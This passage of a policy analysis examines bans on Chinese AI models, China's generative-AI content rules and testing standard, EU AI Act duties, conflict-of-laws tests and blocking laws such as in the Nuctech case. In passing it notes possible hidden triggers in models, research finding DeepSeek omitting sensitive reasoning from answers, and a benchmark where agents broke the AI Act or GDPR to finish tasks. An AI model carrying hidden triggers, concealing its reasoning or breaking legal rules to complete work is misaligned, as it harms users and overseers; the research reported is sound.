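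If hidden triggers are the main worry, it makes little sense to ban DeepSeek and allow Kimi or Qwen, because testers can't rule out a trigger in those models either. The defence act is somewhat more consistent, since it requires the Pentagon to consider excluding models from other companies based in China. There is also a practical argument for banning local copies even when they no longer pose data risks. A central authority can easily check whether an office has DeepSeek, but not whether each office has disconnected its server properly.

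### What a ban achieves once the weights are public

*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. This is true of small models, which a programmer can keep on a laptop, but less true of the largest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and running them requires a cluster of expensive chips. Most people who use such a model rely on a company that hosts it. A government can find those companies, and most large businesses would obey a ban even if inspections were rare.

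A ban on government use is easy to justify when it stops officials from typing confidential material into DeepSeek's website. It can also affect companies it does not bind. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think the DHS order may influence how software firms and cloud providers choose models.

A firm with both federal and private customers is more likely to drop DeepSeek entirely if a separate federal version is expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a help-desk software firm saves $2 million a year by using DeepSeek for its private customers and earns $5 million a year from federal contracts. If it uses DeepSeek for everyone, it loses the contracts and gains only the $2 million, while switching everyone to an American model earns it $5 million. Offering both versions earns it $7 million minus the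 cost of the second version, so it will drop DeepSeek entirely if that version costs more than $2 million a year. Swapping one model for another is often cheap, which makes this outcome less likely. The order's vague wording on third-party products makes it more likely, because the firm may also have to prove that it did not use DeepSeek to develop the federal version.

Adoption figures give no sign that the early bans reduced overall use of Chinese models. In late 2024, Chinese open models accounted for about 1 percent of worldwide use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) cites CNBC figures showing that US companies' use of Chinese models there has exceeded 30 percent of the text processed every week since 8 February 2026, and has reached 46 percent. By that date,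 several states had banned DeepSeek on their devices and Congress had banned it at the Pentagon. The two figures cover different groups of users, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who shop around for low prices. The government bans were also never meant to stop private companies from using Chinese models, so the growth doesn't show that the bans failed.

In South Korea, a ban could easily be credited with a fall in the use of DeepSeek's app that began before it. The tracking service Mobile Index counted about 190,000 daily users there on 28 January 2025 but only about 75,000 on 4 February, just before the ministries blocked the app and more than a week before new downloads stopped. Initial curiosity had faded, and worries about privacy may already have put some people off.

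### China's reply and the charge of protectionism

China responded to the American order on 20 October. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said China would take "all necessary measures" if it caused substantive harm. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that the United States is deliberately raising the costs and political risks of using Chinese models through procurement bans, defence supply rules and congressional investigations.

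Governments answer that they are responding to risk. DHS points to Chinese intelligence agencies' legal access to company systems. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described his government's approach as "country-agnostic".

The charge of protectionism is weak against Italy, which had treated OpenAI the same way and had no comparable domestic developer to protect. It's also weak against South Korea's data protection commission, which let DeepSeek's app return once the company had changed its practices, even though South Korea has domestic rivals such as Naver.

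The charge of protectionism is strongest against the American proposals to restrict private companies. Closed laboratories would probably benefit, and some reportedly lobbied for a ban. The data argument also does not apply to a company that runs the weights itself. A security risk can still be real even if a competitor profits from the response to it. A rule aimed at that risk would exempt models that outsiders can inspect thoroughly, as the purchasing clause partly does for fully open models, and would put American open-weight models through the same security tests as Chinese ones.

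## When two countries' rules truly conflict

Most bans on Chinese models cover government offices, so a developer such as DeepSeek can still serve customers in both Shanghai and Lyon. Chinese regulators expect its model to avoid certain political content, while EU regulators expect documents, tests and labels. These demands differ greatly, but they conflict in the strict legal sense only if a company cannot obey both.

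### The test from an insurance case

The test comes from *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. Nineteen American states and many private plaintiffs accused a group of insurers of agreeing to restrict the liability cover that American businesses could buy. Some of the defendants were London reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain, which had its own rules for their market, and that American courts should decline to hear the claims against them out of respect for British law.

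The court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains that Justice Souter's majority opinion allowed dismissal on this ground only where foreign law required the conduct that American law prohibited. British law permitted the agreement but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making it.

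The US government had proposed a slightly wider test, under which laws would also conflict if obeying American law frustrated a foreign government's clearly stated policy. Justice Scalia, in dissent, wanted courts to weigh other factors too, including where the conduct took place and how much each country had at stake. Under the majority's test, none of this counts, and neither does cost, so two laws don't conflict if a company can obey both, even at ruinous expense.

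The test separates true conflicts between AI rules from two milder cases. In the mildest, the developer can satisfy both governments by following the stricter rule. If New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and another government allows 15 days, the developer can send both reports within 72 hours. In the second case, the developer needs a separate version of the product for each country. If one country requires a chatbot to refuse a question and another requires it to answer, the developer can make the chatbot refuse in the first country and answer in the second.

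Two countries' rules truly conflict when one requires an act that the other forbids, so making a separate version for each country doesn't help. For example, a company cannot obey both countries if one orders it to hand over a particular document and the other prohibits it. This test is useful only if we assume the company stays in both countries, since it could usually avoid the conflict by leaving one.

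### What Chinese law requires a model to say and not say

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) tells providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It then prohibits several kinds of content:

- calls to overthrow the state or its socialist system;
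- threats to national security, and anything that damages the country's image;
- support for separatism, and material that threatens unity or public order;
- terrorist or extremist propaganda, and ethnic hatred;
- violence, obscenity, and false or harmful information.

The same article requires measures against discrimination and respect for intellectual property, privacy and reputation, all requirements a European regulator would recognise. The political items are much vaguer. "Harming the nation's image", for example, could cover an accurate story about a massacre as well as a false one.

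Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The duty to correct the model matters because a website filter does not change the model's weights.

These rules cover only services to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a Hangzhou company that serves only customers in Lyon or to a Shanghai factory that uses a model internally. If a service from abroad reaches the mainland public and breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the internet regulator ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

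China requires services able to sway public opinion to complete a security assessment and filing. This works much like a licence, since a public chatbot needs a filing number. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes how to test a model for this process and has been in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern political and other illegal content and nine concern discrimination. The others include trade secrets, copyright, privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

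A provider prepares three sets of questions and updates them at least monthly:

| Question set | Minimum size | Sample tested | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

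The last set must include questions about China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse every political question. The model has to answer many questions about China without harming the country's image, which gives developers a reason to train it to slant its answers as well as to refuse some questions.

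The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports the filing process, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. The American research centre that translated it doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

Since September 2025, China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have required two kinds of label. People can see or hear the explicit label, such as a notice beside a text or on a video's opening screen. The implicit label is in the file's metadata and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users can ask for a copy without the explicit label if the service agreement makes them responsible for labelling, and the provider must then keep the logs for at least six months. Caixin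 Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu's chatbot began showing an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to text that users copied.

Providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services in China by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had used a simpler local registration, open to products that call a model already on file. Every application must display the name and number of the model it uses. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

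### The European and Chinese duties compared

Suppose the developer in Hangzhou offers the same chatbot in Shanghai and Lyon, and its model is powerful enough to fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The table lists each main EU duty next to the closest Chinese rule.

| EU duty | Closest Chinese rule | How to obey both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model for the AI Office | Explain training data and algorithms to inspectors | Prepare both sets of documents | One version is enough |
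| Publish a summary of the training content | Keep records of where the data came from | Keep the records and publish the summary | One version is enough |
| Respect copyright opt-outs | Do not collect data that others have forbidden anyone to collect | Follow the stricter rule for each source | One version is enough |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Test for the 31 risks | Run both sets of tests | One version is enough |
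| Label AI output | Add explicit and implicit labels | Put both sets of marks on the output | One version is enough |
| No general duty to answer political questions | Refuse some and answer others acceptably | Apply the Chinese rule everywhere, or only in China | One version is legally enough; two serve users better |

Documentation requirements do not conflict, because each authority asks for information and neither set of rules prohibits giving the same information to the other authority. Article 19 of the Chinese measures also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. A separate law against giving data to foreign authorities could create a conflict.

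The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, while the Chinese standard calls only for records that an inspector can check. A developer can do both, because no Chinese rule on generative AI requires it to keep its sources secret, though it might dislike revealing them to competitors.

Chinese and EU rules on copyright are similar. Under the Chinese standard, providers should not collect pages whose owners have refused permission through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should leave alone. EU law also lets rights holders opt out in a machine-readable form. A developer can satisfy both rules by excluding every page covered by either, although this leaves it with less text to train on.

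The Chinese and EU risk assessments test for different things. A model could pass the Chinese tests by refusing to discuss Tibetan independence and still give a hacker excellent help, which the EU's evaluation should catch. Another model could be useless to hackers but fail in China because it discusses Tibet freely. The developer needs to correct both faults, and correcting one doesn't prevent it from correcting the other.

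Developers can also combine labels. The AI Act requires providers to mark artificial images, sound, video and text so that machines can detect them, and in some cases requires the people who use the material to disclose its origin. One file can hold both a European watermark and Chinese metadata. China makes an exception for users who ask for an unmarked copy, but it lifts only the explicit label, so the developer should leave the machine-readable marks in place.

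This leaves political answers, which people usually have in mind when they say that Chinese and European rules conflict. The AI Act does not require a chatbot to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and a company breaks no general EU rule by selling one that won't. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but that ban would rarely cover an evasive answer about history.

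Data protection law comes closer to a true conflict, because it requires personal data to be accurate. Suppose the chatbot repeats a false official Chinese accusation that a Uyghur exile in Munich is a terrorist. The exile could complain under the GDPR. But the Chinese rules do not require the chatbot to repeat the accusation, so the developer could have the model decline to discuss him.

Under the *Hartford Fire* test, none of the six pairs is a true conflict. China prohibits answers that Europe permits, just as the United States prohibited an agreement that Britain permitted. If the developer applies the Chinese rule everywhere, European users lose answers that their own law permits, but the test is only whether the company can obey both laws.

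### Why a downloadable file is harder to split

A developer can easily offer separate versions of a hosted service for different countries. It can add a filter for accounts in Shanghai, or send them to a differently trained model, without changing the service in Lyon. It can't do either for a downloaded copy, which has the same trained refusals wherever it runs.

The Chinese standard makes it difficult for a developer to avoid this by training an open model for the world and adding a filter only to its Chinese service. The standard's 90 percent threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any other processing. If 80 percent of a model's raw answers were acceptable and a filter caught nine-tenths of the others, users would see acceptable answers 98 percent of the time, but the model would still fail because the test uses the 80 percent. The developer has to change the weights, and if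 it publishes them, anyone who downloads them gets the change too.

Open weights still do not create a true conflict today. EU law does not forbid the refusals, so one file can satisfy both sets of rules. That would change if the AI Office decided that a widely used model's political slant was a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce such a risk. No public decision has yet treated political slant this way. If one did, the developer would need a second file for Europe, because the file accepted in China would not comply with EU law.

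Article 2 of the Chinese measures seems to leave room for that second file, since a download for foreigners is not a service to the mainland public. But the developer could not stop people in China from obtaining the European file and running it. The company's managers also live in China, where other laws punish politically sensitive publications, and they may not want to test how far Article 2 protects them. A true conflict would arise only if Beijing required the refusals in every file a Chinese company publishes, while Brussels prohibited them in any file offered in Europe.

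A developer could partly resolve the conflict by training refusals mainly into the model's Chinese answers, because a model can recognise the language of a question even though it can't tell where the user is. But language is a poor guide to location. A reader in Taipei or Singapore who writes in Chinese would get the mainland's refusals, while a student in Shanghai who writes in English might avoid them. The standard also calls for test questions in every language the service supports, so a developer that didn't train refusals into the English answers might fail.

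### How much censorship researchers have measured

DeepSeek's R1 showed the difference between filters and weights in January 2025. Reporters at Wired watched the company's app write a long answer about the treatment of Chinese journalists, which a filter then deleted. When they ran R1 outside DeepSeek's service, the deletions stopped, but some answers still followed the Chinese government's line because of the model's training.

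The same month, Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI, tested R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. The model refused about 85 percent of them. The prompts were chosen to provoke censorship, so that figure isn't a refusal rate for political questions in general.

In a better comparison, published in 2026, political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked Chinese and non-Chinese models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 percent. About 22 percent of the answers DeepSeek's model did give were inaccurate, compared with at most 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. The inaccuracies may matter more than the refusals, because readers are less likely to notice them.

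Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared the reasoning it wrote before answering with its final answers. Sensitive material sometimes appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or softened in the answer, so a lack of knowledge alone does not explain those cases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models tested for slant as well as for how easily attackers could hijack them. Three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as four American models did. The center ran downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the result. The center is part of a government that competes with China, and it chose which narratives to count, but Pan and Xu found a gap in the same direction with a different method.

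The center later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A programmer known as xlr8harder had reported a similar pattern in March 2025, after asking several models to write 50 texts critical of governments. A large Qwen model complied readily in English but with only about half of the requests in Chinese. Even Perplexity's retrained version of R1 refused many requests in Chinese.

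These experiments establish that some Chinese models refuse political questions or give slanted answers even when used abroad, but they are weaker evidence that Article 4 caused each refusal or slant. Chinese websites were censored long before chatbots existed, so a model trained on them would learn some of the same gaps without any instruction. The current standard also took effect after most of the tested models were released, though it grew out of earlier technical guidance, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The sharp differences between languages fit both explanations, since the Chinese-language web is more heavily censored and developers have most reason to train refusals in Chinese. All the models in these studies have successors, which may behave differently.

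### A benchmark built on both legal systems

None of those studies tested whether a model also follows European law. In *EADC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from nine Chinese laws and guidelines and four EU laws, including the Interim Measures, the AI Act and the GDPR. Its 4,435 questions cover discrimination, fairness, privacy and values. Some hide an illegal request in jargon or role-play, and others split an illegal task into harmless-looking steps. One type of question presents a dilemma in which obeying one law means breaking another.

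Each question comes with points that a good answer must include and points that it must avoid. Including the required points counts for 60 percent of the score, and avoiding the forbidden ones counts for 40 percent. An answer that covers three of four required points and includes one of two forbidden ones scores 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65.

The 24 models scored between 16 and 79 out of 100. GPT 5.5 came first, and the best open model, Intern-S2-Preview from China, scored 59. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33. Three legal experts averaged 73, but they answered only about 2 percent of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The researchers adapted a language model to grade the answers.

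A model that left every answer blank would score 40, because it would include nothing required but also nothing forbidden. Ten of the 24 models scored lower. A low score can therefore mean that a model said forbidden things, or only that it missed the legal problem, and a cautious refusal earns partial credit whether or not the law required one.

In the questions with hidden risks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 65 on values and 8 on fairness. France's Mistral Medium 3.5 had almost the same gap, 69 against 10, so DeepSeek's gap may not be a sign that Chinese content rules shaped its training. Zhang and colleagues suggest the gap arises because general moral values are common in training text, while fairness depends more on specific legal rules.

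The main results do not separate Chinese law from EU law or give a score for the dilemmas, so they cannot show whether a model that does well under one system does badly under the other. Researchers could test this by asking a model political questions and grading each answer under both Article 4 and European law. If the comparison of duties above is right, many answers would pass both, and the failures would mostly be answers that give false information about a real person.

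Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* describes more than 3,000 trials in which 12 models worked as agents in simulated offices and customer services, where finishing the job could mean breaking the EU's AI Act or GDPR. The models complied in between 7 and 54 percent of the trials. Models that so often break one legal system's rules to finish a task are unlikely to determine reliably which of two systems applies. A developer that needs different behaviour in China and Europe would therefore have to build in that difference and test it.

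### Apple's entry into China

Western companies entering China face the same comparison in reverse, and Apple has gone further than most. Apple Intelligence reached the United States in autumn 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* attributes the delay to strict regulation and to the absence in China of the Google and OpenAI models that Apple uses elsewhere.

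China first approved Apple Intelligence in July 2026. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) named Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's reported partners. Apple then needed further clearance for its phones. In October the industry ministry published updated licence records for the Chinese version of the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone. According to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (China Daily, 2026), the records list filing numbers for three AI models: Apple's own, Alibaba's Qwen for text, and Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang for images.

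Apple's own filing number shows that China does not exclude every foreign company's model. Apple can run its own smaller model on the phone and use Alibaba's for harder requests. For models that run on a device, the national standard requires the device to check generated text against a keyword library, update that library when online, and keep safety logs. A phone can carry its model across a border, so Apple can't rely on a filter in a Chinese data centre alone.

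Developers received a test version with Qwen built in on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). It has 18 features, including live translation of calls and tools for summarising and proofreading messages. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that Chinese users will not get Siri AI, the image generator Image Playground or the newer version of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. Tools that write text will also be limited. A Yicai report of 9 November, linked in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), said that Apple's filing now covered tablets and laptops too. As of 2 December, the public release was still due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

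Apple's case is clearly one that separate versions can resolve. An iPhone in Shanghai and an iPhone in Boston can run different models, so Apple breaks no American law by obeying China's. To comply, Apple accepted a two-year delay, fewer features and some loss of control. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, told the news agency AFP that working with local partners was a "structural concession" over the AI experience in China. He blamed the delay on the cost of compliance, not on slow research. Apple had a strong reason to comply, since the research firm Omdia estimates that more than 110 million iPhones in China can run the features.

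OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would find this arrangement harder to copy. AFP reports that they have themselves banned or restricted Chinese users and are unlikely to get clearance. Apple sells phones and can use another company's model for some of their features, but if OpenAI used Qwen to answer its Chinese customers, it would be selling them Alibaba's product.

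## Laws and threats that punish obeying a foreign regulator

A developer can follow China's chatbot rules and still obey the EU, but some laws are designed to make obeying two governments impossible. A blocking law forbids or penalises obeying certain foreign laws or orders, so even an ordinary demand, such as the AI Office's request for a document, can leave a company unable to satisfy both governments.

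### A request for records held in Hangzhou

Suppose people in Lyon use a chatbot made by the developer in Hangzhou, and the AI Office asks the developer for its systemic-risk test records, which are stored in Hangzhou. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same ban for personal information, which the records might contain if the developer tested the model on real users' prompts. The AI Office probably counts as a law enforcement body, since refusing its requests can lead to fines.

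| Developer's choice | Risk in China | Risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Beijing for approval first | None | A fine if approval comes too late or never |
| Offer a substitute, such as access to the model through an API | Low if no stored data leaves China | The AI Office may still insist on the records |
| Hand over the records without approval | Fine of up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000) and loss of its business licence; up to 5% of turnover if they contain personal information | None for the request itself |
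| Refuse | None | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restrictions on the model |
| Leave the EU market | None | Possible fine for the earlier refusal |

A developer with a turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum fine of €60 million in the EU. In China, the maximum would be about €600,000 for ordinary data but €100 million for a serious breach involving personal information. Which regulator can collect its fine matters more than the amount, so a developer with few European assets would probably obey China.

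The developer could reduce the risk by keeping more of its paperwork in Europe from the start. Its EU representative must already hold a copy of the technical documentation, but an investigator's follow-up questions tend to be about information that the documentation does not contain.

No request of this kind to a Chinese developer is publicly known. The Commission did not name the companies that received its August requests, and Bot Mutiny names only OpenAI and Anthropic in its account of the requests about the summer's incidents. The closest case is from January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, so it didn't need to rely on Chinese law.

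China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The investigation gives Chinese developers a reason to be careful about data leaving the country.

### The Nuctech precedent

EU courts have considered both Chinese articles in a case involving Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer of security scanners. In April 2024 Commission inspectors visited its Polish and Dutch offices to find out whether Chinese subsidies were distorting competition in the EU. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech's subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, citing Articles 36 and 41 and a state secrets law under which the people responsible could face up to seven years in prison.

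The court's president refused in August 2024. The EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) gives several reasons that would also matter to an AI developer:

- The Chinese laws forbid disclosure only without approval, and Nuctech had not shown that it had asked for any.
- Nuctech had not suggested another way of supplying the information.
- It had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, and it could later seek compensation for any Chinese fines.
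- Companies that choose to do business in the EU "cannot, in principle, rely on the rules of a third State" to resist EU law. Otherwise they could defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad.

The Hangzhou developer should therefore ask Beijing for approval as soon as the request arrives, and keep proof that it asked. Unless Beijing refuses, the developer would have trouble persuading an EU court that the conflict exists.

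Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice also declined to suspend the demand in March 2025. These rulings were preliminary. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June. The law firm expects the result to affect investigations under other EU laws, possibly including AI law. Nuctech's subsidiaries never showed that they couldn't open the mailboxes from Europe. A developer with only a representative there may have nobody in the EU who can open its files, which could help its case. But the court also held that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU.

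On 15 May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the European Commission's demands improper and forbade any organisation or individual to carry them out or assist with them. Nuctech can now point to an explicit prohibition, which it lacked in 2024. Mei (2026) argues in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that the prohibition probably won't help Nuctech in Europe, because EU law does not excuse a company for disobeying on another government's orders. Mei sees asking China for an exemption as Nuctech's only way out.

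A German court has been more lenient with a company facing conflicting EU and US laws. According to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), someone used their GDPR right to ask a service provider whether US agencies had accessed their data. The provider refused to answer because US secrecy law forbade it, and in June 2025 the Regional Court of Bonn accepted this defence. But the court relied on the United States still being a constitutional democracy, so a Chinese developer could hardly count on the same treatment.

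### Chinese and European blocking laws

Articles 36 and 41 concern only data. China also has two broader instruments, and the EU has had a blocking law since 1996.

| Law | Foreign measures it covers | How a company can be excused | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU blocking statute (1996) | Listed US laws on Cuba and Iran | The Commission authorises it to comply because refusing would cause serious harm | An Iranian bank's case against a German telephone company |
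| China's blocking rules (2021) | Foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese parties' dealings with third countries | Exemption from the commerce ministry | US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, May 2026 |
| China's regulation on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | Any foreign measure that the government finds improper | Exemption from the justice ministry | EU investigations of Nuctech in May 2026 and JD.com in August 2026 |

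None of the three is known to have been used over AI. The 2021 rules fit the Hangzhou case poorly. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that they address foreign laws that interfere with Chinese companies' trade with third countries, such as a US penalty for buying Iranian oil. But an AI Office request concerns the developer's own business in the EU.

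China's regulation of April 2026 would fit much better. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists the factors officials must consider, including whether the foreign country has an appropriate link to the conduct and whether the foreign measure harms China's interests, and officials may add any other factor they think relevant. A company that defies a prohibition order risks fines, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on trade, travel and sending data abroad. Foreigners who help carry out the measure can have their assets in China frozen or be refused entry, and a Chinese company that suffers as a result can sue them.

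Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* interprets the Nuctech order as aimed mainly at third parties whose help the Commission needs. In an AI case, these could include the developer's EU representative, its cloud provider, or outside experts the AI Office appoints to evaluate the model. The threat would be serious for a cloud company with customers in Shanghai, but Mei considers it largely symbolic for firms with no assets in China.

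So far these orders have not stopped the Commission. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports the second order, issued on 19 August during an investigation of JD.com's takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy. The Commission finished the investigation anyway and approved the takeover on 3 November after JD.com made commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether JD.com had a Chinese exemption.

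Withholding evidence can also make a company's position worse. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* describes an EU subsidy case from around 2010 in which Chinese banks withheld loan records from the Commission, citing confidentiality. The Commission used higher interest rates from Taiwan instead, concluded that Chinese paper makers had received cheap loans, and won in court. The AI Act has no equivalent rule that lets regulators assume the worst when evidence is withheld, but it has little need for one because failing to supply required documentation is itself a breach.

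As Zhang reports it, China's reply to the US ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies did not include a blocking order. The ban mainly concerns what American agencies buy, so it would be hard to call it an intrusion into China.

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying certain American laws, which it lists. The EU adopted it in response to US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied it to a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. If the evidence suggests that a company cancelled a contract to comply with American sanctions, the company must show that it had another reason. The list doesn't include US export controls on AI models. Adding them would do little for users in Paris, because the statute can't bind a San Francisco company that runs the servers.

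The EU also limits what companies can give foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The EU can therefore object to how China uses Articles 36 and 41, but it cannot very convincingly object to the principle of restricting such disclosures.

### American warnings, tariffs and visa bans

The United States has a blocking law against foreign boycotts, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel, but has not passed one against EU digital rules. It has relied on warnings and threats instead.

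On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson warned that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign governments might break the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. For example, a company that promises strong encryption and then weakens it for a foreign government could be deceiving its customers. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and two British laws. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* that applying policies designed for foreign laws to American users could also violate the Act.

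Ferguson was objecting to the de facto Brussels effect. He said foreign governments might be counting on companies to simplify their work by using the same policies everywhere, according to Insurance Journal (2025). His warning raises the cost of using the same policies everywhere, labeled *g* in the earlier comparison. In that example, applying the safety evaluation worldwide cost 30 and a separate European version cost 120, so the developer would split the product only if the American legal risk added more than 90 to *g*.

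A company can usually obey both governments by applying the foreign rule only to foreign users. Apple did something similar in February 2025, when it withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups only in Britain, after a reported British demand for access. An AI developer would have more trouble if the EU required it to train a refusal into the model's weights and the FTC treated the same refusal as censorship of Americans. Neither has happened. The FTC ordered nothing in its letters, and no case against a recipient on this theory is publicly known.

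**Tariffs.** Four days after Ferguson's letters, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or digital market rules he considered discriminatory. In early September the Commission reportedly postponed a fine against Google after the EU's trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine later that week, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows trade penalties against unfair foreign practices. In December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that could be affected, including the French AI developer Mistral. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many tariffs does not authorise them, which removed his quickest way to impose tariffs. Section 301 remains available but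 requires an investigation first.

**Visas.** In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as a European commissioner. The other four campaigned against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. None of the five worked for the AI Office, but its officials could reasonably worry that they might be barred too.

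CFG reports that the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed large technology companies' communications with EU officials about the Digital Services Act. If the committee also subpoenaed communications about the AI Act, a developer might be less frank with the AI Office about a model's faults.

None of this had stopped the EU by autumn 2026. When reporters asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, as Uuk reports. Less visible effects are harder to rule out because a decision not to open a case, unlike the postponed Google fine, usually doesn't become public.

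### Whether EU law intrudes on American sovereignty

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, has extended this argument to AI. It claims that global companies have an incentive to apply European standards widely instead of maintaining different versions, so Americans would use products shaped by officials they did not elect and can't remove (Hackney, *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*). Heartland's Jack McPherrin wants decisions about American AI to "remain accountable to Americans".

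The EU replies that it regulates its own market. An American company that sells in Paris follows the same rules as a French one, and it can choose not to sell there. The AI Act's duties for models do not require a developer to give a customer in Boston the European version.

Heartland is right about the incentive. But the developer decides whether a change made for Europe also applies in Boston, and American legislators can forbid or require it there. EU rules limit those legislators' power much less than the argument suggests.

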